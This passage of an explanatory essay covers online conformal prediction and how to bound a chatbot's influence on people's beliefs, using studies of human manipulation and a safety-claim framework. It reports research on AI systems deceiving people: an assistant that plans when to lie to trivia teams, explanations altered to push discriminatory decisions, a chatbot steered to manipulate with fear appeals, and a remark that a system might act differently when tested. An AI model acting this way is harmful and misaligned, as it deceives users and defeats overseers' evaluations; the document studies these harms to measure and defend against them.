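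Researchers have tried to reduce this need for feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lets the team choose when to ask for the true response, but it assumes an oblivious adversary. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies the case where the team receives only partial feedback.

### Why long-run coverage is a weak guarantee

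A procedure can also achieve 90% long-run coverage against any adversary while ignoring the data, by giving nine readers out of ten the whole scale and the tenth an empty interval. Bastani and colleagues call this "cheating", and they found that adaptive conformal inference can do something similar. They presented cases in order of their nonconformity scores, an order in which split conformal prediction would have covered none of them. The adaptive method achieved the right overall coverage, but it did so by giving the whole range for most cases.

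Even when the intervals are informative, the misses can all fall on the harmful cases, as they can under marginal coverage. If a scammer sends harmful messages to 500 of 10,000 readers, the intervals could miss all 500 of those readers' responses and still meet a 90% target, which allows 1,000 misses.

A patient scammer can also exploit the update rule by first sending 1,000 harmless messages whose effects the network predicts almost perfectly. With no misses, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the margin shrinks to about the 40th percentile of the calibration errors. If the scammer then switches to messages that cause very large prediction errors, the intervals can miss 134 readers in a row before they widen to the whole scale. The overall miss rate is still 11.8%, within the guarantee.

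Later methods also try to control coverage over shorter periods. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) lists as an open question how to guarantee long-run coverage against an adversary while keeping prediction sets informative when conditions drift.

### Coverage for each group and margin

Bastani and colleagues repair part of this weakness with multivalid coverage. The team lists groups of people or messages, which may overlap, and divides the possible margins into bands. Coverage then has to be close to the target for every combination of group and band:

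| coverage when the case is in group G and the margin is in band i − (1 − α) | ≤ error(n),

where n is the number of rounds with that combination. The cheating strategy now fails, because its widest intervals have 100% coverage and its empty ones have 0%, and neither figure is close to 90%.

For each combination of group and band, the method records how far coverage is above or below the target. When a new reader arrives, the method usually looks for two neighboring bands whose records, summed over all the reader's groups, have opposite signs. It then chooses at random between two nearly equal margins on either side of the border between those bands. Both margins cover the response with almost the same probability, but they count towards different records. With the right odds, the expected changes in the two records nearly balance, whatever distribution the adversary has chosen.

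This requires that no single score is too likely, since otherwise two nearly equal margins could have very different coverage. Whole-number ratings can break this condition, but the team can restore it by adding a little noise to the scores.

The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method could do much better. Even if each interval had exactly a 90% probability of covering its response, coverage over 400 readers would typically differ from 90% by about 1.5 percentage points through chance. But the constants in the proof are large. With 20 groups and ten bands, the proof limits the expected error only to roughly 80 percentage points, even after a million rounds with the same combination of group and band. Bastani and colleagues believe that the proof overstates how much the number of groups and bands matters.

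Multivalid prediction did much better than this in experiments. One experiment added different amounts of noise to stock returns in 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Multivalid prediction had the correct coverage in each group, while adaptive conformal inference didn't. When the cases were sorted by score, the multivalid margins followed the scores instead of widening to the whole range.

As with other group guarantees, the misses within one combination can still all occur among the readers whom a message harmed. The team also has to define the groups using only what it knows before the reader responds.

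### What regret adds

Many online learning methods guarantee low regret, meaning that their total loss is little or no higher than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a 90% interval, the usual loss comes from quantile regression. It is 0.9 for each point by which the margin is too narrow and 0.1 for each point by which it is too wide.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret doesn't guarantee coverage against an adversary. In a version of the paper's example adapted to the belief scale, the prediction errors alternate between 50 and 100 points, and the team's margins alternate between 49 and 99. Each margin is one point too narrow, so the loss is 0.9 every round. The best fixed margin is 100, with an average loss of 2.5. The team therefore has no regret, but its intervals miss every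 response.

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each margin the team used, it checks whether a different margin would have been better in the same rounds. In the example, replacing 49 with 50 and 99 with 100 would reduce the loss to zero, so the test detects the failure. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the scores are spread out enough, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each margin. Low swap regret within each group gives multivalid coverage, so existing algorithms for low swap regret can provide it too.

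They also extend adaptive conformal inference to overlapping groups. The margin is a sum of one amount per group, as in the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, and each response changes the amounts for that reader's groups. The coverage error for a group seen in T_G of T rounds is at most on the order of √T/T_G. Ignoring constants, the bound for a group with a 2% share is about 50 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 5 after a million. In experiments, this method reached the target coverage faster than that of Bastani and colleagues. But its guarantee doesn't hold separately for each margin, so alternating between the whole scale and an empty interval within a group would still satisfy it.

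*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) removes the need to choose a step size for this kind of method and proves the strongest known limits on group coverage error over a finite number of rounds.

### Steering people in simple games

The guarantees above hold against an adversary of unlimited skill. Several experiments have tested what real adversaries can do with a neural predictor of human responses.

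Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a neural network to people's behavior in a game. They then trained an adversary against the network until the adversary could steer the simulated players, and tested it on new people recruited online.

| Game | People used to fit the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares to win rewards | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% |
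| Press a key for one symbol but not for another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more than a partner that acted at random, and the fair one left a smaller gap in earnings |

In the first game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It placed many of the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them. In the investment game, the selfish adversary repaid generously at first to gain trust, then kept more of the money. In the key-pressing game, the adversary received no information about the individual player and only chose the order of the symbols. It caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials.

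The network had predicted that players would choose the target square 76% of the time, but they chose it 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the players they tested may have differed from those used to fit the network. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations where the network has no data and predicts badly. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli described the research as theoretical. The games were short and the stakes small, and the results don't show that the same approach could change someone's beliefs.

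Some people were much harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed manipulation in the choice and key-pressing games and classed 36% of people as resistant. A measure of each person's behavior before the manipulation correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility. An attacker could use such a measure to choose targets in advance, whereas the chatbot that learned to exploit gullible users had to find them through feedback.

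### A false teammate

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested an adversary in conversation with groups. They put 75 university students into teams of three, and each team answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever had the correct answer.

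For the first ten questions, the assistant was right 75% of the time. For the other 15, it decided when to lie by using a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate member, if that member was wrong. The trust model was a small neural network for 13 teams and a cognitive model for 12. In the cognitive model, trust depends on how often someone has been right or wrong.

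The neural attack reduced the teams' scores (p < 0.01), and reduced them more than the cognitive attack did (p < 0.05). Scores also fell under the cognitive attack, but this could have been chance (p = 0.12). The network had also been better at predicting how the students would divide their points, which suggests that a more accurate model of people makes a more effective attacker. But the two attackers also had different goals and planned different numbers of rounds ahead, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

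The students gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but by then it had already lowered their scores. They learned the correct answer after every question. People asking about a sleep remedy may never get such clear feedback, which could make a false adviser harder to detect. The lack of feedback would also make the attack harder to plan, because the attacker's model needs accurate records of who was right.

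### Altered explanations

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered an AI system's explanations but not its recommendations. Each explanation used numbers to show how much each fact or word had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. For each of four tasks, they fitted a small neural network to people's decisions, then used it to find explanations that would push new participants towards a chosen answer.

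In the hostile version, the chosen answers discriminated between groups, for example by predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the helpful version, the chosen answers were the ones most likely to be correct.

| Task | People used to fit the network | Network's accuracy | People who saw hostile explanations | Effect of hostile explanations | Effect of helpful explanations |
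|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess whether someone earns over $50,000 | 78 | 74% | 82 | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | 80 | 79% | 92 | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Spot political bias in a text | 72 | 65% | 71 | Less fair (p < 0.01) | More accurate |
| Spot toxic language | 42 | 76% | 65 | Possibly less fair (p < 0.1) | No clear change |

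(Fairness here means similar error rates for the two groups. In the political bias task, the difference was in how often people overlooked bias, and in the other tasks it was in how often they wrongly gave a positive answer, such as "will reoffend".)

Participants rated the hostile explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones. They generally noticed nothing unusual, so a team couldn't rely on complaints to detect such an attack. The study covered only numerical explanations, and each person made just 15 decisions.

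### Better predictors help both sides

A more accurate predictor makes calibrated bounds more useful. If a team halves its network's errors, a 40-point margin shrinks to 20 points. The team can then rule out ratings above 80 for readers with predicted ratings of up to 60, instead of only up to 40. Accurate models can also help people directly, as Li and Yin's helpful explanations did, or expose attacks. For detection, George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to each user's behavior and looking for changes outside the normal range.

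An attacker can use the same predictor as a simulated person to practise on, and a better simulation can make the attack more effective. In a study by Dezfouli and colleagues, an adversary trained against a standard learning formula steered the network fitted to human players to its target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

Attackers probably need less accuracy than safety teams do, because an attacker only has to shift some decisions, while a useful bound has to exclude an outcome for most people. Li and Yin's network predicted only 65% of decisions correctly in the political bias task, yet this was enough to steer people. If a safety team wanted 90% prediction sets from the same network, and the network was equally unsure about everyone, the team could give a single answer for at most 29% of people, because 35% of those answers would be wrong. For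 the other 71%, the set would have to contain both answers.

Keeping the predictor secret offers limited protection for narrow tasks, since Li and Yin needed only 42 to 80 people to fit each of theirs. Secrecy may matter more for open conversation, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained their model of persuasion on more than 56,000 conversations, which few attackers could collect. It seems sensible for a team to improve its predictor to get better bounds but restrict access to it, especially the ability to score large numbers of draft messages.

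### Small changes to an image and free text

Researchers have another kind of guarantee against adversaries, which applies to small changes in a network's input. For an image classifier f and an image x, it has the form

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x.

*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* mentions a network whose answers on images of handwritten digits provably stay the same when an attacker changes each pixel's brightness by no more than a small amount ε.

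The guarantee is useful for images because such changes rarely affect what a person sees, though some altered images can fool people who have very little time to look. A slightly altered 7 is still a 7, so the network's answer should stay the same. But a small change to a message can change the reader's response, so a guarantee that the prediction stays constant doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Adding "not" to "this pill is proven to work" reverses the claim, and a predictor that gave both versions the same rating would be wrong about at least one of them.

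The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a message has changed, because a scammer can rewrite every sentence and keep the meaning. Even if a scammer can replace only three words in a 200-word message, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10²⁰ versions, too many for a team to test on people. And a scammer who writes the chatbot's messages doesn't have to stay close to any approved text.

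Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested freely written explanations on 205 people. Each person saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. For 30 of them, the answer was wrong and a language model had written the explanation to make it convincing. The language model followed preset styles, such as citing statistics, and didn't use a learned model of the participants.

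| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People who said they relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The researchers had removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so the remaining ones were probably more convincing than typical output. But a real attacker could filter explanations the same way.

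A team can instead limit how much more likely the chatbot is to send any given message than a safe policy would be, as in the earlier method for optimized chatbots. This avoids measuring how similar two texts are. But it works only while the team controls which messages the chatbot sends, because a scammer who has taken over the chatbot can remove the limit.

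## Influence as a difference between two responses

The intervals so far cover the rating a person gives after reading a message. Influence is how much the message changed that rating. A high rating alone doesn't show influence, because a reader who rates the insomnia claim 85 may have believed it for years.

Statisticians define this change with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after the message, and Y(0) the rating the same person would give at the same time without it. The individual effect is

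τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Each person either reads the message or doesn't, so researchers observe only one of the two ratings. They can't calculate anyone's τ, even afterwards, without assuming something about the missing rating.

### Why a bound on the rating is not a bound on influence

Suppose one reader has an interval of 60 to 100 and gives a rating of 85, but would have given 85 without the message too. The message had no effect, even though the interval includes alarming ratings. Another reader has an interval of 0 to 70 and gives a rating of 65, but would have given 5 without the message. The interval correctly excluded ratings above 80, but the message still raised the rating by 60 points.

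A bound on ratings does limit one kind of influence. If at most 3% of readers end up above 80 after reading a message, then the message pushed at most 3% of readers above 80. This limit is far too high when most of those readers already believed the claim, and it doesn't apply to changes that stay below 80.

### Two populations with the same data

Consider two imaginary populations, each made up of two equal halves.

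| | Rating without the message | Rating with the message | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, first half | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Population A, second half | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Population B, first half | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Population B, second half | 60 | 40 | −20 |

In a randomized experiment, a coin toss decides who reads the message. In both populations, half the people who read it give 40 and half give 60, and the same is true of those who don't. The experiment correctly shows an average effect of zero, but even with a million participants it can't show whether the message changed nobody's response or everybody's. The distribution of individual effects is not identified, meaning that different distributions produce the same data. Choosing between them requires a further assumption or another kind of measurement.

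Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, derive what can be learned from a randomized experiment of unlimited size. Suppose 20% of readers rate the claim above 80 without the message and 30% do with it. The message could have moved anywhere from 10% to 30% of readers above 80, and anywhere from 0% to 20% from above 80 to 80 or below. A person's effect is 1 if the message moves them above 80, −1 if it moves them to 80 or below, and 0 otherwise. When the shares of readers above 80 with and without the message both lie between α and 1 − α, the only valid interval for this effect runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible value.

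Rare outcomes allow narrower intervals, but these can be misleading. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial of 50,000 people in which a treatment cures 3%, hurts 1% and does nothing for the rest. The single value 0 is then a valid 95% interval for the individual effect because it is right for 96% of people, but it misses everyone the treatment hurt.

An experiment can sometimes show that a few people were strongly affected. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) analyzes chromosome damage in people exposed to benzene. With 90% confidence, the largest individual effect was at least 14.2 on the study's measure of damage, and the 15th largest was at least 1.1. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) develops this kind of inference for the whole range of individual effects. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the largest effects, but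 the benzene figures are only lower limits.

### Conformal intervals for an individual effect

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) builds intervals that are valid however the two potential outcomes are related. The method starts with people in the experiment, who are each missing only one of the two ratings. Suppose a reader saw the message and gave a rating of 70. Conformal prediction, calibrated on people who didn't see it, gives an interval of 10 to 90 for the reader's missing rating. Subtracting that interval from 70 gives an effect between −20 and 60.

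A new reader is missing both ratings. The simplest method has three steps.

1. Use the people who saw the message to build an interval for Y(1), with a miscoverage rate of α/2.
2. Use the people who didn't see it to build an interval for Y(0), also with a rate of α/2.
3. Subtract the top of the second interval from the bottom of the first to get the lower limit on the effect, and the bottom of the second from the top of the first to get the upper limit.

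The effect can fall outside this range only if at least one rating falls outside its own interval, which happens with probability at most α. In a randomized experiment, the researchers know each person's chance of seeing the message, so this guarantee holds for a finite sample even if the network predicts badly. If that chance varied, for example with age, the weights used for covariate shift correct for it. Without randomization, coverage is approximately right if the researchers estimate either these chances or the percentiles of the ratings well.

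The resulting intervals are very wide. Suppose the network predicts a rating of 60 with the message and 50 without it, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% intervals for the two ratings are 11 to 100 and 1 to 99, so the 90% interval for the effect runs from −88 to 99, which is nearly the full possible range of −100 to 100.

Lei and Candès also describe a nested method. It builds effect intervals for people in one part of the experiment, then trains a second model to predict the ends of those intervals from people's descriptions. A final conformal step preserves the guarantee. Without that step, the intervals were much shorter and still reached the 95% target in simulations based on a large trial of a behavioral program for students. However, Zhang and Richardson point out that these simulations assume the two potential outcomes vary independently,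 which may not be true of real people's ratings.

The shorter version was still not very informative about individuals. When Lei and Candès applied it to data modelled on the student trial, no interval lay entirely above zero unless α was more than 0.25. None lay entirely below zero, even with α = 0.5.

These guarantees are also marginal, meaning that they hold on average across people. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) simulated people with 20 recorded characteristics. With a 90% target, one existing method covered 94.5% of effects overall but only 62.3% in the worst-covered tenth, where effects varied most. Giving more weight to people in the calibration set who resembled the new person raised coverage in the worst tenth to 98%. The intervals were about as long as before, except that 4.7% of them were infinite.

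Some readers may either dismiss a message or accept it completely. For such cases, *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (Ge, Li and Zhao, 2026) uses prediction sets that leave out the unlikely ratings in between. The method also handles several versions of a treatment, such as different drafts of a message.

### Data without random assignment

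A company may have millions of chat logs but no experiment. People who ask a chatbot about herbal pills probably differ from those who don't, in ways their profiles don't record. If they were already more hopeful about the pills, comparing their ratings with other people's would exaggerate the chatbot's influence.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) measures this strength by a number Γ. Knowing the hidden factor can multiply or divide a person's odds of receiving the treatment by at most Γ. Suppose people with a certain profile have a 50% chance of asking about the pill. If Γ = 2, knowing a person's private hopes could lower that chance to 33% or raise it to 67%. The method widens the conformal intervals enough to keep their coverage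 for any hidden factor up to that strength. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) independently developed an equivalent procedure in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*.

For each person, Jin and colleagues report the smallest Γ at which the interval includes zero. In data on a program to change students' mindsets, 7.2% of students had a value above 2. If the true Γ is at most 2, the method has at most a 10% chance of wrongly classifying a random student as having benefited. But that 10% is a share of all students, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out that all of the 7.2% were errors. The true Γ also can't be determined from the data.

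### Narrower intervals from an added assumption

Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, narrow the intervals by assuming a correlation ρ between Y(1) and Y(0) among people with the same description. In Population A the correlation is 1, and in Population B it is −1. If the 90% margins for the two ratings are a and b, the margin for the effect is

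√(a² + b² − 2ρab).

With errors that have a standard deviation of 25 points, a and b are both about 41 points.

| Assumed correlation | 90% margin for the effect |
|---|---|
| −1 | ±82 points |
| 0 | ±58 points |
| 0.5 | ±41 points |
| 0.9 | ±18 points |
| 1 | 0 |

(The table assumes that the researchers know the average effect for people with each description. Bodik and colleagues recommend widening the interval to allow for error in that estimate.)

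The first row shows that much of the width is unavoidable. Even with perfect knowledge of how ratings vary in each group, a 90% interval that allows for every possible correlation must be about 164 points wide.

To find plausible values of ρ, Bodik and colleagues looked at 30 cross-over studies, in which each person receives both treatments at different times. The correlation was above 0.5 in 25 of them, and the lowest was about 0.17. In data on twins, where one twin's outcome stands in for the other's missing one, it was about 0.6. They also describe how to calculate a lower limit for ρ when some people have more detailed records. For the twins, this limit was about 0.4 if they assumed the remaining correlation was not negative, and about −0.1 without that assumption.

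A positive correlation seems likely for many messages, since people inclined to believe in remedies will probably give higher ratings either way. But a pushy message might convince doubters and annoy believers, lowering the correlation or even making it negative. In simulations with a correlation of −0.5 or lower, every competing method except the simple one of subtracting two intervals fell well short of its coverage target. A team that assumed too high a correlation could also fall short of its target.

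### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safer and a riskier fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. They gave a rating from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with the chatbot for at least five turns, and then gave a second rating.

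The chatbot had a hidden goal of steering each person towards one option. With explicit steering, its instructions were to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. With non-explicit steering, its instructions were to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A comparison group instead read cards that also favored one option.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed from the opposite side of 50 to the favored side. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started neutral or in agreement moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They also recorded whether people would commit part of a bonus payment to a donation, an investment or a supplement trial.

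| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
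| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot had the largest effect in finance, where both versions had more influence than the cards on all three measures. In health, only explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards, and non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. The differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant. People were also asked for a commitment that cost no money, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser. The chatbot clearly increased these commitments only for policy, where about 40% signed, compared with 34% after the cards.

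All of these comparisons are average effects. In finance, explicit steering flipped 65% of the people who started on the other side, and the cards flipped 35%. By Zhang and Richardson's formula, between 30% and 65% of these people would have flipped only with the chatbot, and up to 35% only with the cards. A 90% interval for any one person's effect on this measure would have to include three possibilities: flipping only with the chatbot, flipping only with the cards, and the same outcome with both.

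The study assigned people at random and recorded numerical ratings, so a team could apply Lei and Candès's method to the original data. But to bound the chatbot's total influence, the team would also need a group that saw nothing persuasive, since the cards changed beliefs too. To predict who is susceptible, it would need background information collected from participants before the conversation. Participants were asked about their attitudes to AI only afterwards, when the conversation could have affected their answers.

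A strict bound would also require more people. For 99.9% coverage of the effect, the simple method needs 99.95% coverage of each rating, which requires at least 1,999 people for calibration in each group. The finance groups had between about 1,000 and 1,150 people, some of whom would be needed for training. Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a bound calibrated in one country might fail in another.

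### Measuring before and after

A researcher could also ask each person for a rating before the message and another after it, and treat the difference as the effect. The difference equals the effect if the person would have repeated the first rating without the message. In Population B, these ratings would show that half the readers had moved up and half had moved down.

People's ratings also drift for other reasons, and a comparison group can show by how much. Suppose some readers rate the insomnia claim, read an unrelated text about gardening, and rate the claim again. If a conformal margin of 15 points covers 90% of these changes, it also gives a 90% interval for the second rating that a reader of the message would have given without reading it. A reader who went from 40 to 75 would probably have given between 25 and 55, so the effect of the message is probably between 20 and 50 points.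 Without the first rating, the margin would be about 41 points.

This is probably the most practical way to narrow effect intervals, although its coverage is still an average over readers. It works best over a few minutes, because news, conversations and ordinary changes of mind add to the drift over weeks, as in Park and colleagues' two-week retest.

Asking readers for a rating before they see the message can also change their response to it. A reader who has just answered 20 may want to appear consistent and answer 30 after the message, instead of the 60 they would otherwise have given. Another may guess the purpose of the study and resist. Asking everyone in both groups first doesn't solve this, because the experiment then measures the message's effect only on people who have already given a rating.

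Researchers can test whether asking the first question changes the message's effect by randomly assigning who gets that question as well as who gets the message. This creates four groups and is called the Solomon four-group design. If the message raises final ratings by 20 points among people who weren't asked first and by 12 among those who were, asking reduced the average effect by 8 points. Equal average effects would not prove that asking had no effect on individuals, since increases for some readers could cancel out decreases for others.

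Cross-over studies avoid relying on a single first rating, but they require the first treatment to have no lasting effect on the second measurement. A drug may meet this requirement by leaving the body between the two periods, but readers can't undo having read a message. Showing the message only in the second period turns the study back into a before-and-after comparison.

### Influence and manipulation

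A large effect isn't necessarily harmful. If a chatbot shows a reader good evidence that the herbal pill doesn't work, the reader's rating might fall from 80 to 10. A false warning that insomnia will soon cause dementia would be manipulative even if it raised the rating by only five points. A limit on effect size would therefore forbid the honest message and allow the dishonest one.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers evidence that people can assess for themselves, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their reasoning. They treat manipulation as a harm even if it fails, and changes in belief or behavior as a separate harm if they go against the person's interests. The flipped and strengthened beliefs in the study could have resulted from rational persuasion, manipulation or both.

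To measure the methods separately, the researchers had a language model check the chatbot's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering had similar effects on people's policy beliefs. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that attacked other groups or cast doubt on outside sources were more likely to.

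These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear or guilt when people were already resisting. The labels are also uncertain. The language model agreed with expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary raters on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases.

Isolating the effect of manipulation requires comparing a person's rating after a manipulative message with the rating the same person would have given after an honest message arguing for the same thing, rather than after no message. The study's two steering conditions come close to this comparison. Explicit steering flipped 14 percentage points more beliefs than non-explicit steering in health, but only about three points more in finance, where the difference was not statistically significant. These differences are averages too, and some of the replies with non-explicit steering were also manipulative.

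## From coverage to a probabilistic safety claim

Suppose a team wants to claim that a chatbot's probability of harmful influence is below 1 in 10,000 per conversation. A coverage guarantee describes only how often the team's intervals contain people's responses, so the team needs six premises to get from that guarantee to the safety claim.

1. Harm is a measurable response. If a conversation harms someone, a stated measurement records it.
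2. The bound concerns the effect. It limits the change the chatbot caused, rather than the rating the person ended up with.
3. Calibration represents deployment. The calibration cases are exchangeable with the cases in use.
4. The bound holds for those at risk, and not only on average.
5. The intervals exclude harm. The chatbot sends a message only if no harmful effect lies inside the interval.
6. The error rate remains acceptable at scale. The intervals miss at most 1 response in 10,000, and that is rare enough for the number of people and conversations.

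If all six premises are true, harm can happen only when an interval misses the true value, so the conclusion follows.

### Measuring harm and its cause

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative safety guarantees, but also explains why harm is hard to define for a chatbot. Whether advice harms someone can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in may track harm well until a system optimizes against it. For example, a chatbot trained to keep belief ratings low might learn to sell the herbal pill without changing anyone's rating.

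The team can reply by choosing a measurement that overcounts harm. It could count every rise of more than 40 points in a person's belief in a listed false claim, whether or not the person acts on it. That avoids most arguments about borderline cases. The measurement still leaves out harm that doesn't show up in the belief rating, so the team has to name the measurement in its safety claim rather than claim safety in general.

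The second premise requires a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If the bad outcome is rare even among the chatbot's users, the team can count every case as caused by the chatbot, which gives an upper bound on the number it caused. If the outcome is common even without the chatbot, as belief in a popular remedy may be, the team needs ratings from before the conversation or a comparison group.

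### Who and when the calibration covers

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that bound is 63%, and reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention. The bound may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

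The best reply is to test on a random sample of real conversations, so that neither the users nor the chatbot can treat them as special. The result applies to the test period. To extend it to later periods, the team has to assume that people won't change much, which is more plausible for the next month than for the next five years.

The fourth premise fails for ordinary conformal intervals because their guarantee is an average over people. If the overall harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and all the harm falls on a vulnerable 2% of users, the rate for those users is 1 in 200. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied papers sometimes describe conformal intervals as "personalized" despite this averaging.

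No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual, but a team can test a group it can identify or set a stricter overall target. To protect every group that makes up at least 2% of conversations, the overall target is at most 1 harm per 500,000 conversations, and a team would need about 1.5 million conversations without harm to show that it meets this target.

### Whether the intervals can exclude harm

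Individual changes in belief vary so much that the fifth premise is very hard to meet. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI agent trying to change it. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, with a standard deviation of 25. With an interface that flagged manipulative tactics during the conversation, the average was only 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was still 22.6. If these shifts were normally distributed, about 16% of people moved more than 40 points towards the agent's goal without the interface, and 5% did with it.

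To be 99.99% confident that a typical person in the first group won't move more than 40 points, a team would need prediction errors with a standard deviation of at most 6.6 points. The predictor would then have to explain 93% of the variance in the shifts. Peng and colleagues' twins, with an average correlation of about 0.2, explained roughly 4% of the variance in people's answers.

The team can make the premise true by design if the chatbot withholds every message whose interval includes a harmful effect and sends a standard reply instead. With current predictors, the chatbot would withhold nearly every message. If only a tenth of messages pass, the miss rate among them could be as high as 1 in 1,000 even when the overall rate is 1 in 10,000.

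### How many harm-free conversations a claim needs

For the last premise, the team has to show that harm is rare and then decide whether it is rare enough. If the true harm rate is p and conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/10,000, this probability falls to 5% at n = 29,956. A team that observes about 30,000 independent conversations with no harms can therefore claim a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the team observes one harm, it needs about 47,000 conversations to make the same claim, and if it observes two, it needs about 63,000.

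A good system can easily fail this test.

| True harm rate | Chance of no harm in 30,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |

For comparison, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in nine studies. Even if all of them had talked to the same chatbot and none had been harmed, the result would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 3,400 on the rate of harm.

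The measurement also has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly records harm in 1 conversation in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false alarms in the 30,000 conversations. If it detects only half of real harms, the team needs twice as many conversations.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 harms per million conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It might be tolerable if 100 people briefly believe in a useless sleep remedy, but not if 100 people start drinking again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limits on how often harms of each severity may occur, ideally chosen through public deliberation. That seems better than a single p for "harmful influence", but the most severe harms then need the lowest limits and so the largest trials, and they are also the harms that are least ethical to risk in a trial.

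### Bounding responses or counting harms

The 30,000 conversations support a safety claim without a neural predictor. The team lets people use the chatbot, measures what happens and counts the harms. It could instead compute an interval for each person's response and check whether the interval excludes harm, but this wouldn't reduce the amount of human data needed.

To see why, suppose the team wants 99.99% coverage. The minimum of 9,999 calibration people isn't enough, because about 37% of calibration sets that size give coverage below the target. For 95% confidence in the coverage that one deployed system will have, the team needs the largest of n errors, where

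0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

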